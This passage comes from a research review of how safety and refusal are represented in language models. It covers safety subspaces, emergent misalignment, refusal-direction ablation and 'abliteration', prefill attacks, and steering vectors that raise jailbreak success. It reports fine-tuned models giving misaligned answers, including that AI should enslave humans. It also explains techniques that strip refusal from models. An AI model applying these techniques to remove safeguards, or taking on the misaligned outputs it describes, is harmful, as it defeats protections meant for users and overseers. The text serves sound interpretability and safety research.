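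Safety-trained models therefore contain a small set of weights that are needed for harmful writing but not for most other tested abilities. We don't know how much of the rest of the mechanism is shared, because the method excludes the most widely used weights from the start. The answer may also depend on the kind of component that researchers look for. Orgad and colleagues cite work by Ponkshe and colleagues, who looked for linear subspaces of the weights that serve only safety and found no clean separation.

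## Comparing training updates: whether safety has its own part of weight space

Researchers use pruning to find weights that a finished model needs. They can also subtract a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards to get the update, which is the change that training made. A model with a billion weights is a point in a space with a billion dimensions, and an update is the step from one point to another. If safety had its own part of this space, safety training would move the model in directions that other training did not. All the combinations of those directions would form a safety subspace.

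Several methods for protecting models depend on the idea that safety has its own part of weight space. Developers often train a finished model further on their own data (fine-tuning), which can weaken its refusals even if the data are harmless. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) lists defences that confine fine-tuning to directions thought not to affect safety. It also accepts recent evidence that safety has no separate subspace.

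### Projecting one update onto another

That evidence comes from *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), in which Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues studied five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. They calculated an alignment update for each model by subtracting the pretrained version's weights from those of the released chat version. This update includes everything the model learned after pretraining, such as how to follow instructions. For two of the Llama models, they also report results for a narrower safety update, made by training the pretrained version only on answers labelled safe.

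The update to a weight matrix is also a matrix, so singular value decomposition can break it into perpendicular directions and rank them by how much of the change lies along each. The top *k* directions define the candidate safety subspace. If these directions are the columns of a matrix U, then for any later update Δ, the part inside the subspace is UUᵀΔ and the part outside is Δ − UUᵀΔ. Subtracting the inside part is the same operation as removing a refusal direction from an activation, but applied to changes in weights.

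Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned each chat model on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers. They added only the part of each new update that lay inside the subspace back to the chat model. If the subspace were specific to safety, this should have preserved much of the effect of the harmful training but almost none of the effect of the maths training. As controls, they used directions drawn at random from the same decomposition and directions from a random matrix.

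The subspace captured no more of either update than random subspaces did, but the part it captured had more effect. The table shows how much of the full effect of fine-tuning remained when only a quarter of the directions were kept, calculated from Ponkshe and colleagues' scores. The maths test used school problems, and another language model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Maths gain, top directions | Maths gain, random matrix | Harmfulness gain, top directions | Harmfulness gain, random matrix |
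|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions make any learning more effective, whether useful or harmful. This fits the two smallest models well, where the top directions roughly doubled both effects. In the three larger models, the advantage was clearer for harmfulness than for maths. But fine-tuning raised maths accuracy in these models by only 7 to 11 percentage points, so a one-point difference changes the share of that gain by about a tenth. The results count against a subspace that serves only safety, but a subspace could still matter somewhat more for safety than for maths.

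The next experiment was closer to how someone might use such a subspace. The team fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay inside the subspace. They hoped to reduce harmfulness without losing maths ability, but both declined together. Removing the top alignment directions reduced maths ability more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

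In Llama 2, for example, the full contaminated update raised maths accuracy from 20% to 30% and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. With half the directions left, the scores were 25% and 2.15, so a larger share of the increase in harmfulness was removed than of the gain in maths. But directions from a random matrix gave exactly the same scores, so the improvement came from shrinking the update and not from knowing the alignment directions.

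### How much the updates overlap

A safety subspace might still exist somewhere other than in the top alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates. If Q₁ and Q₂ are matrices whose columns are the main directions of two updates, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the numbers of directions, then:

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(*k*₁, *k*₂)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. A floor and a wall, for instance, are two planes that share one line, so their overlap is 0.5. The overlap expected by chance is the larger of *k*₁ and *k*₂ divided by the number of dimensions. For two planes, this is 0.67 in three dimensions but 0.002 in a thousand. An overlap of 0.5 is therefore unremarkable in three dimensions but far above chance in a weight matrix, which has many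 more dimensions.

If safety had its own subspace, training a model to be safe and training it to be harmful should both change the weights within that subspace, in opposite directions. The overlap measure ignores sign, so these two updates should overlap most. All pairs overlapped more than chance predicts, but in the chat models the largest overlap was between the maths and harmful updates. In the models with the narrower safety training, it was between the maths and safety updates.

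The result for the chat models may have a simpler explanation. The maths and harmful updates started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, whereas the model's developer had produced the alignment update by other means. This can't explain the result for the safety-trained models, but their training had only a modest effect. It lowered the pretrained Llama 2's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while the released chat version scored 1.74. An update that adds little safety is a weak test of whether a safety subspace exists. However, the same pattern appeared when a small Llama model was trained with a different method to prefer safe answers over harmful ones.

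How separate safety is from the model's other abilities may also depend on the training method. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared ordinary training, which adjusts all the weights, with LoRA, which adds a small trainable matrix to each weight matrix. The similarity between the safety update and the model's existing main directions was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and above 0.4 with ordinary training. So safety training can use a nearly separate subspace, although it usually doesn't.

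*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a correction with at most 20 directions can restore a model's safety after harmful fine-tuning. This is evidence that the correction is compact, but not that it is specific to safety. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) found that distinctions unrelated to safety, such as English versus French, also take up very few dimensions in the activations of safety-trained models.

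### Emergent misalignment

If most training uses shared directions, fine-tuning on one subject could easily change behaviour on others. Emergent misalignment is the clearest example. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) describes the original experiment, first reported in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some of these answers, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, and the fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time.

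In a control experiment, training on the same code didn't produce similar misalignment when the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. This suggests that learning to write insecure code isn't enough to cause the other misaligned behaviour. If it were, this would be vertical pleiotropy. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent implied by the examples matters, not just their content.

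Another control distinguished this misbehaviour from the loss of refusal. Models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, while models fine-tuned to comply with such requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. Emergent misalignment also appeared in a pretrained Qwen model with no safety training, so it can't simply be damage to something safety training added.

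### The features behind the broad effect

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. From the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, they selected the ten that most strongly affected misalignment when added or subtracted.

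Wang and colleagues named the strongest feature "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. On their account, fine-tuning on bad medical advice strengthens a malicious character because that character makes such advice more likely, and the model then shows the character's other habits too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62%.

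On this account, the persona feature is horizontally pleiotropic because it promotes both the narrow behaviour and the broad one. But it doesn't affect every kind of misbehaviour. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas adding a sarcasm feature did. "Misalignment" therefore covers several traits, and different fine-tuning datasets produced different mixtures of them.

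Honesty also seems to be partly separate from other aligned behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Pushing its activations towards honesty raised that score to at least 74.6%, but the model still gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time.

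It is less certain that the same mechanism operates whatever the training data. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who found a single direction that caused misalignment when added and reduced it in many fine-tuned models when ablated. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that in Soligo and colleagues' tests, such directions from models with different training data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. The similarity was low, and sometimes negative, between directions from models trained on advice or conversation and those from models trained on code. Ablating a model's own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment, but ablating the direction from an insecure-code model increased it. The mechanism may therefore be shared only among models trained on data in similar formats, although Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active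 after training on both code and advice.

Some of the evidence may also reflect superficial properties of the data, such as response length. Wang and colleagues needed only 120 examples of secure code to reduce misalignment in an insecure-code model to 0.1%, which might suggest that fine-tuning had made a single, easily reversed change. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Experiments that change features directly are therefore safer evidence than the speed of a model's recovery.

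### Preventing the broad effect but not the narrow one

If the broad misbehaviour depends on particular weights, removing them before fine-tuning should prevent it. Orgad and colleagues tested this with their pruning method on one Llama and two Qwen models. They used separate datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme-sports advice. For each dataset, they fine-tuned a copy of the model and collected its bad answers. They then pruned the original model, using these answers instead of answers to harmful requests, and fine-tuned the pruned model on the bad advice.

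Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment in every model and dataset. After medical training, an unpruned Qwen model told a user fed up with her husband to consider stealing from him, while the pruned model suggested couples' therapy. Removing random weights of similar size had no such effect, and removing the weights for harmful answers helped only occasionally and much less. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was coherent and outside the subject of the training data, so neither garbled text nor the narrow behaviour itself could affect the result.

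A pruned model might have stayed harmless because it could no longer learn from the bad examples. To check, the experimenters gave it 1,000 prompts from the same data they had used to choose the weights, where a failure to learn should have been most visible. A judge model rated how strongly each answer showed the trained behaviour. After fine-tuning, pruned and unpruned models scored almost the same, and far higher than models that had not been fine-tuned.

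This is the strongest evidence that the narrow behaviour doesn't cause the broad one, because the pruned models kept the narrow behaviour but showed much less of the broad one. The experiment resembles the one that blocked myostatin's signal in one tissue at a time, except that here the two effects could be separated. The weights also seem to have much the same function across subjects. Pruning the weights identified from one dataset usually reduced the misalignment caused by another, and the sets for different datasets overlapped more with one another than with the weights for trivia questions.

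As a side effect, removing the weights identified from the sports data significantly lowered coding scores in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. The experiment doesn't show that removing these weights from an already misaligned model would cure it. They may be necessary for the misbehaviour to spread during fine-tuning but not for it to persist afterwards.

### Shared directions and specific weights

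These pruning results and the finding that safety has no subspace of its own can both be true. Singular value decomposition ranks the directions of an update by the size of the change, not by its importance for a behaviour, so a small set of weights can be specific to safety even when the update's main directions are shared.

Suppose a weight matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. Training changes nearly all of them by 0.001 for general learning, and changes 100 scattered weights by 0.01 only for safety. Measured by squared size, those 100 changes make up about 0.06% of the update. The update's top directions will reflect the general learning and overlap with the top directions of other updates. Yet setting the 100 weights to zero could still stop a safety behaviour and leave most other behaviours intact.

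The two methods also treat shared components differently. When Orgad and colleagues prune, they can keep a weight that ordinary tasks need and still remove its neighbour. A top direction usually involves nearly every weight in the matrix, so removing it changes specific and shared weights together. Pruning is therefore better for finding a small specific part, while comparing top directions better shows how much of the whole change is shared.

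Ponkshe and colleagues also found that activations on harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more with activations on maths prompts than with those on other harmful prompts. This is compatible with a refusal direction, since one direction among thousands has little influence on this measure of overlap. They agree that a direction can control refusal in a particular model at a particular layer, but dispute that safety has its own stable subspace that would survive further training and that developers could edit without affecting other abilities.

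A weight may also be crucial for refusal even if safety training hardly changed it, and a large change may have no effect on refusal. Similarly, a geneticist who compares the DNA of two strains learns where they differ, but not which differences matter, and a gene that is identical in both may still be essential to the trait. If Wang and colleagues are right about personas, the mechanism behind emergent misalignment exists before fine-tuning, and the update only makes it more active. Projecting a later update removes part of what the model has just learned but doesn't disable any mechanism it already had, so the experiment can't show what refusal in the finished chat model depends on.

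Researchers could connect knockout experiments with comparisons of training updates by taking the weights whose removal stops refusal and resetting them to their values before safety training, instead of to zero. If the model stopped refusing, the changes safety training made to those weights would be necessary for refusal. If it still refused, the weights would be necessary but the changes would not, and a comparison of updates would have missed those weights.

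## Testing other behaviour after refusal is removed

Removing a component that serves only refusal should change the model's behaviour only on requests it would otherwise refuse. If the removal also makes the model worse at mathematics or more optimistic about the stock market, either the component has other functions or the removal damaged something else. Most teams that remove refusal check for such off-target effects with a handful of standard tests, and a few have looked at behaviour those tests don't cover.

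Finding an effect is easier than telling whether it is horizontal, vertical or spurious. The table gives the classification that best fits current evidence for each main effect.

| Effect of removing refusal | Likeliest classification |
|---|---|
| Lower scores on TruthfulQA | Partly spurious, the rest probably horizontal |
| Lower scores on hard reasoning tests | Undecided |
| Models more often say they meant the harmful answers that someone else began for them | Partly vertical, partly spurious |
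| More optimistic predictions about stocks | Horizontal or spurious |
| Higher or lower stated confidence in those predictions | Horizontal or spurious |

### Knowledge and school mathematics

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues tested all 13 models before and after removing the refusal direction. Their tests included MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Except on TruthfulQA, scores fell by less than 1% on average, and most changes were indistinguishable from noise.

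Two models were exceptions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K and lost two points on MMLU. The larger Yi model lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on a test of common sense. The damage from the same edit can therefore range from almost none to noticeable, even within the Qwen family.

These experiments had no control edit. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) also removed random directions as a control. It tested six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 MMLU questions. Removing the refusal direction changed scores by +0.7 to −2.1 points, and removing a random direction changed them by +0.5 to −0.6. The largest drop, in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, is weak evidence of damage because each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

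A model's MMLU score can stay the same while its other behaviour changes. In the 12-billion-weight Gemma model, Nguyen and colleagues found no refusal direction they could remove without changing responses to harmless prompts too much. They removed the best candidate anyway, and concluded that this also removed a substantial amount of ordinary behaviour. Yet the model's MMLU score went from 71.2% to 71.3%. MMLU answers are single letters, so a model can change a great deal in how it writes and what it tends to say without scoring lower.

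### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA consists of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, scores fell for all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by 3.2 on average. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would fall about once in 8,000 tries.

As an example, Arditi and colleagues asked a Llama 3 model why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original model disputed the premise and said there was no conclusive evidence. The edited model called the question eternal and acknowledged that there was no definitive proof, then listed reasons why governments might hide the truth. Arditi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, subjects on which models also learn to refuse, so they are not surprised that models with and without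 refusal answer differently.

Wollschläger and colleagues used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, in which the model writes nothing. It assigns probabilities to a list of true and false answers, and its score is the share of the probability that goes to the true ones. A model can't refuse in this format, so the vertical-sounding explanation above, that the model says false things because it no longer refuses, can't directly account for a lower score. Removing the direction must also have changed the probabilities the model assigns to the answers.

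Evidence from pretrained models gives some independent reason to expect the direction to have other functions. Arditi and colleagues examined four models that had not yet learned to refuse, and found that the direction was already much more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Safety training seems to have repurposed an existing signal. If other parts of the model still use it for its earlier purpose, removing it will affect more than refusal.

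### How much of the loss comes from the tool

Before attributing the drop in TruthfulQA scores to the loss of refusal, we need to know whether the experimenters removed anything else. The standard refusal direction is computed from harmful and harmless requests, which differ in subject and tone as well as in whether the model refuses them, so removing the direction may also remove some information about subject and tone.

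Wollschläger and colleagues optimized directions to limit changes in how the model responds to harmless requests. These directions suppressed refusal about as well as the standard direction, so any difference in side effects must come from the choice of direction. The table shows how many points each model lost on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Loss with the standard direction | Loss with the optimized direction |
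|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The optimized direction reduced the loss by 10% to 61%, with an average of about 40%. This part of the side effect was spurious, like the chromosome defects in flies whose *claret* deletions also damaged the neighbouring gene. Other tests mostly showed the same pattern. In the Llama model, the MMLU score fell by 2.6 points with the standard direction but did not fall with the optimized one.

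About 60% of the TruthfulQA loss remained. A better search might reduce it further, but probably not to zero. In the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the optimized direction had helped least, the team repeated the search with increasing weight on avoiding side effects. At first the side effects shrank with little loss in refusal suppression, but beyond a certain point, removing the resulting direction no longer suppressed refusal well. At least for this method and this model, controlling refusal brings some side effects.

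The method used to weaken a direction also matters. Arditi and colleagues compared removing the refusal direction with subtracting a fixed amount of it from every activation. Suppose activations measure 5 units along the direction for harmful requests and zero for harmless ones. Removal leaves both at zero. Subtracting 5 units also brings harmful requests to zero, but it pushes harmless ones to −5, where activations don't normally lie.

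The two methods suppressed refusal about equally well. To measure side effects, the team calculated how badly each edited model predicted text the original had written in response to harmless instructions. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the average loss per token was 0.195 before the edit, 0.213 after removal and 0.441 after subtraction. Subtraction did more damage than removal in all 13 models. Since both methods targeted the same direction, the extra damage comes from the way subtraction edits the model rather than from the loss of refusal.

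Arditi and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues, who used a different method, further training, to stop models from refusing and also found lower TruthfulQA scores. A side effect shared by two such different methods is less likely to be an accident of either one, so the remaining loss seems more likely to reflect something that refusal shares with rejecting false claims.

### Long chains of reasoning

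The tests on which scores hardly change after an ablation mostly require short answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues used three tests that require long reasoning: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (difficult reasoning puzzles). They gave each test to four reasoning models before and after removing the refusal direction taken from the chain of thought. Scores fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons, usually by 5% to 30% of the original score.

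Answer length may be part of the explanation. Suppose an edit gives each token a 0.01% chance of introducing an error from which the model can't recover. A four-token answer, the limit Nguyen and colleagues set for MMLU, would fail for this reason once in 2,500 attempts, while a 3,000-token chain of reasoning would fail 26% of the time. An edit can therefore look harmless on MMLU and do substantial damage to long reasoning.

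After the edits, more chains of thought ran into the length limit, and some turned into gibberish or repeated themselves endlessly. The share of unfinished chains stayed below 5% in most cases, but it rose from 2.4% to 39.9% when the team removed the direction taken from the end of the prompt in GPT-OSS-20B. The chains that did finish almost always led to harmful answers, so the edit was very effective at suppressing refusal but also did a lot of other damage.

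Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that refusal and general ability are partly entangled in reasoning models, which would be horizontal pleiotropy. It is equally plausible that the apparent entanglement is an artifact of their method. They averaged the reasoning direction over whole chains of thought, so it may include parts of ordinary reasoning. Removing a random direction from the same models, or a direction optimized to spare harmless responses, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

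The size of the drop is also uncertain for individual models. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three percentage points. The drop in scores across 10 of 12 comparisons is more informative than any single comparison.

### Whether a model meant what it said

Prefilling, or supplying the first words of a model's answer, often gets the model to answer a request it would have refused. Nguyen and colleagues examined whether models recognize afterwards that such an answer wasn't really theirs. After each answer, they asked the model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

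They measured recognition as the share of ordinary answers that a model labelled as intentional, minus the share of prefilled answers that it labelled as intentional. The original Llama 3.1 model labelled 56.2% of its ordinary answers and 28.6% of the prefilled ones as intentional, a gap of 27.6 points. The table shows how removing the refusal direction or a random direction affected the gap in five models. Each figure in the last column is an average over ten random directions.

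| Model | Original gap | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3, 14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

Removing a random direction (last column) also narrowed the gap in four of the five models, and in the larger Qwen model it closed the gap about as well as removing the refusal direction did. The random edits left the gap intact only in the larger Gemma model. Much of the effect in the other four is therefore spurious, though without this comparison it would look like strong evidence that recognition depends on the refusal direction.

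The random edits greatly changed these reports but hardly changed MMLU scores, so a model's answers about its own intentions seem to be much more fragile than its knowledge. An experimenter needs to know how much these answers change after an unrelated edit before treating a change in them as a side effect of losing refusal.

The rest of the effect may be vertical. With the refusal direction removed, the Llama model said it had meant 60.6% of its answers, whether prefilled or not. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a loss of introspection. But a model that no longer refuses would often have given a harmful answer without the prefill, so it may be right when it says it meant the answer. The loss of refusal would then have removed the difference the model was supposed to recognize, while its ability to recognize such differences might be intact.

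The models' explanations also suggest that refusal plays a role. When Llama models disowned a prefilled answer, they cited a policy or ethical guideline about half the time, and Gemma models cited a failure of their safety protocols about as often. Qwen models usually said only that they hadn't intended it. In another test, when the team prefilled harmless text unrelated to the request, the Qwen models had almost no gap, so their apparent recognition depended on the harmful content and not on whether they had written the text themselves.

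The Gemma models, by contrast, showed a gap at least as large for harmless prefills as for harmful ones, so some of their recognition can't depend on noticing harm. If removing the refusal direction also closed the gap for harmless prefills, the vertical explanation would fail for Gemma, because refusal is irrelevant to those answers.

"Introspection" may be too strong a word. When Nguyen and colleagues instead asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, the three larger Qwen models almost always answered no, whether the response was ordinary or prefilled. A model that could identify where its words had come from should have done better on both questions.

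### Stock predictions by edited models

People who publish "uncensored" versions of open models often edit the weights so that the model can no longer write along the refusal direction. This edit, informally called abliteration, has the same effect as removing the direction from the activations. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether models edited this way also make different decisions when there is nothing to refuse.

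The models played the research director of an investment fund. For each stock, a model read reports from four analysts and the transcript of a debate, then predicted whether the price would rise or fall. It also gave its confidence, a time horizon, the main risks, and a one-sentence "confession" that argued against its own decision. Fafuła tested four models: the original and edited versions of one Gemma 4 model and one Qwen 3 model. Each model made five predictions per week for each of 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions.

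Fafuła chose the task of predicting weekly stock movements because they are close to a coin flip, so a lasting difference between two versions of a model must reflect what they are inclined to say and not what they know. None of the models showed any skill at the task. The original models also never refused in their 10,800 decisions, so lost refusals can't explain any of the following changes.

| Change after the edit | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3 |
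|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Expressions of uncertainty per 100 words of confession | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Predictions with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

The 95% confidence interval excludes zero for every figure in the table. The market's rise during most of the period can't explain the added optimism, because both versions of each model read the same material. The edited versions were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

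The models' stated confidence had little relation to how consistent their predictions were. The edited Gemma model's stated confidence was slightly lower than the original's, but it was no more likely to change its prediction when asked again. Each of the four models gave the same prediction in more than 90% of repeated trials.

### What Fafuła predicted, and two contaminated runs

Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the main data. Only the prediction that the edited models would be more optimistic clearly succeeded.

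The second prediction was that the edited models would less often report a confidence of 0.45 or lower. Hardly any version reported a figure that low, so the test could show very little. Fafuła then tried a threshold of 0.60, chosen after seeing the data. At that threshold, Gemma's share of low-confidence answers rose from 16% to 30%, contrary to the prediction.

The third prediction was that the confessions would contain fewer words of doubt. Fafuła had planned to fix the list of words in advance but compiled it only after the run, so he reports the result as exploratory. The result depends on which words are counted. Both edited models used words such as "risk" and "uncertain" less often, but words such as "although" and "despite" more often. With both kinds of word on the list, expressions of doubt increased in Gemma and decreased in Qwen.

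Fafuła also caught two errors that could have produced false side effects. One was in a pilot study that compared original and edited models compressed with different software. The edited model appeared more confident than the original, but when Fafuła repeated the comparison with uncompressed models, the edited Gemma's reported confidence was lower than the original's. The pilot result therefore partly reflected the difference in compression.

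The second error affected the main study. The edited Gemma model came with an outdated file for formatting prompts, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła discovered this by comparing the number of tokens each version had received, discarded that model's data and collected all 5,400 decisions again. Both errors would have looked like pleiotropy, though neither had anything to do with the edit to the refusal direction. They are a reason for caution about other studies that use edited models from the internet without such checks.

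### Two edits and no control edit

Fafuła compared each edited model only with its original, not with a copy given an unrelated edit of the same size. The study therefore can't show whether the optimism comes from removing refusal or would follow from almost any edit.

With many decisions, the study measures precisely how these two models changed, but two edits are weak evidence about what removing refusal does in general. The confidence intervals account for differences between weeks but not between edits. If an arbitrary edit were equally likely to make a model more or less optimistic, two edits would both increase optimism a quarter of the time. The same person edited both models with a procedure that isn't fully public, so the edits may also have changed more than the refusal direction.

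Fafuła argues that general damage would make a model erratic and bad at following instructions, whereas these models still produced valid output and shifted in a consistent direction. This rules out severe damage. But the random edits by Nguyen and colleagues also left general ability intact, and all ten pushed the larger Qwen model's reports about itself in the same direction. An edit unrelated to refusal can therefore cause a consistent shift in an otherwise competent model.

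Confidence rose in one model and fell in the other. Fafuła takes this as evidence against the idea that edited models are just less inhibited, since lower inhibition should have made both more confident. The argument is reasonable, but we would also expect opposite shifts from arbitrary edits. The shifts could equally reflect real pleiotropy that depends on the model, just as a knockout can have different side effects in different strains of mice.

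The effect on optimism can't be vertical, because refusal never occurred and so never changed. It is therefore either horizontal or spurious. The refusal direction might still have influenced the original models. Many assistants learn to be careful about financial advice, and a weak refusal signal could make a model's predictions more cautious without making it refuse. Removing ten random directions from the same two models would test whether the optimism is specific to refusal, and would take fairly little compute.

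### Changing other traits

If refusal shares components with other behaviour, interventions on that behaviour should also affect refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested this in six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models (*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, 2026). They calculated directions for traits such as openness, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, none of which is explicitly about refusal. They then added or subtracted each direction and measured how often the models answered harmful requests.

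Nearly every trait changed the rate of harmful answers, usually by less than 15 percentage points on plain harmful requests. When the experimenters also used a simple jailbreak, some traits raised the rate by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. A trait's meaning was a poor guide to its effect. Making a model more sycophantic generally made it more compliant, as one might expect, but making it more willing to coordinate with other AI systems made it safer.

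The angle between each trait's direction and the refusal direction predicted the trait's effect on safety much better. In five of the six models, traits whose directions pointed towards refusal made the model safer and those pointing away made it less safe, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest Qwen model showed no such relationship. The experimenters also tested one direction of each kind on harmless requests in the Qwen models. The direction pointing towards refusal made the models refuse more of these requests, and the other made them refuse fewer.

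The overlap with refusal explains less of the effect on safety than these correlations suggest. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each trait's direction that lay along the refusal direction, the effect typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. Both results can be true if, for every unit along the known refusal direction, each trait's direction has four equally powerful units along other directions that also control refusal. The known overlap would then predict the total effect perfectly, but removing it would reduce the effect by only a fifth. Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that refusal has several directions makes this plausible. Later layers may also restore some of the signal that the experimenters removed.

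Unlike a knockout, adding a direction can push activations further than they would normally go, so the experiment shows what these directions can do to refusal, not what refusal normally depends on. Some of the overlap may also be spurious. A direction meant to represent sycophancy could include general compliance because the examples used to calculate it differed in both respects.

### Training models to recognize prefilled answers

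Training a different behaviour can also affect refusal. Nguyen and colleagues trained nine models to say that they had meant their ordinary answers but not the prefilled ones. The training widened the recognition gap in every model with at least eight billion weights. It also made most models more likely to go along with a harmful prefill, in one case by 28.6 percentage points.

This happened even though the experimenters trained only the answer to the follow-up question and never the harmful text. They suggest that a model uses the same weights to continue a prefilled answer and to judge it afterwards, so training the judgement also changes the continuation. If so, the pleiotropy is horizontal, because the weights serve both behaviours directly. But the effect also depends on how the experimenters trained the models, and the existing results don't show whether training on an unrelated question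 would have weakened refusal as much.

### Saying "I can't know that"

Abstention, or declining to answer for lack of information, is probably the behaviour most similar to refusal. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied it in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with three sets of unanswerable questions: those that lacked necessary evidence, those that had no mathematical solution and those that rested on a false premise. For each set, they calculated a direction from answerable to unanswerable questions. They then used singular value decomposition to extract what the three directions had in common.

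Adding this shared abstention direction made the models abstain on 78% to 100% of answerable questions of the same kinds, and on 88% to 93% of trivia questions not used to find it. The direction partly aligned with the refusal direction, but the two produced different replies. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra), Llama replied that history records no such person when the abstention direction was added, and that it couldn't provide that information when the refusal direction was added.

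The two behaviours are nevertheless connected. Lim and colleagues found the abstention direction without using any harmful prompts, yet when they pushed the models away from abstention, the models stopped refusing between 72% and 100% of harmful requests. Someone who wanted only to make a model less hesitant about difficult questions could therefore accidentally disable much of its safety training.

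Removing the part that overlaps with refusal weakened this effect in two of the three models but didn't eliminate it in any. The remaining effect may come from other directions that contribute to both behaviours, which would be horizontal pleiotropy. It could also be partly spurious, because the push in Llama and Qwen was large compared with the activations, and a push of that size may disrupt refusal whatever its direction. The experimenters didn't count garbled responses as failures to refuse, which excludes the crudest disruption but not subtler kinds.

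The connection with abstention might also explain the fall in TruthfulQA scores. Many TruthfulQA questions have a false premise, as did one of the three kinds of unanswerable question that Lim and colleagues used. If the signal for refusing harmful requests overlaps with the signal for rejecting a false premise, removing the first would weaken the second. The edited Llama model's answer about UFOs fits this explanation, because it went along with a premise that the original model had disputed. An experimenter could test this by removing only the part of the refusal direction that doesn't overlap with abstention. If the explanation is right, the model should stop refusing harmful requests but keep most of its TruthfulQA score.

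## Compensation: how other components can hide the effect of a knockout

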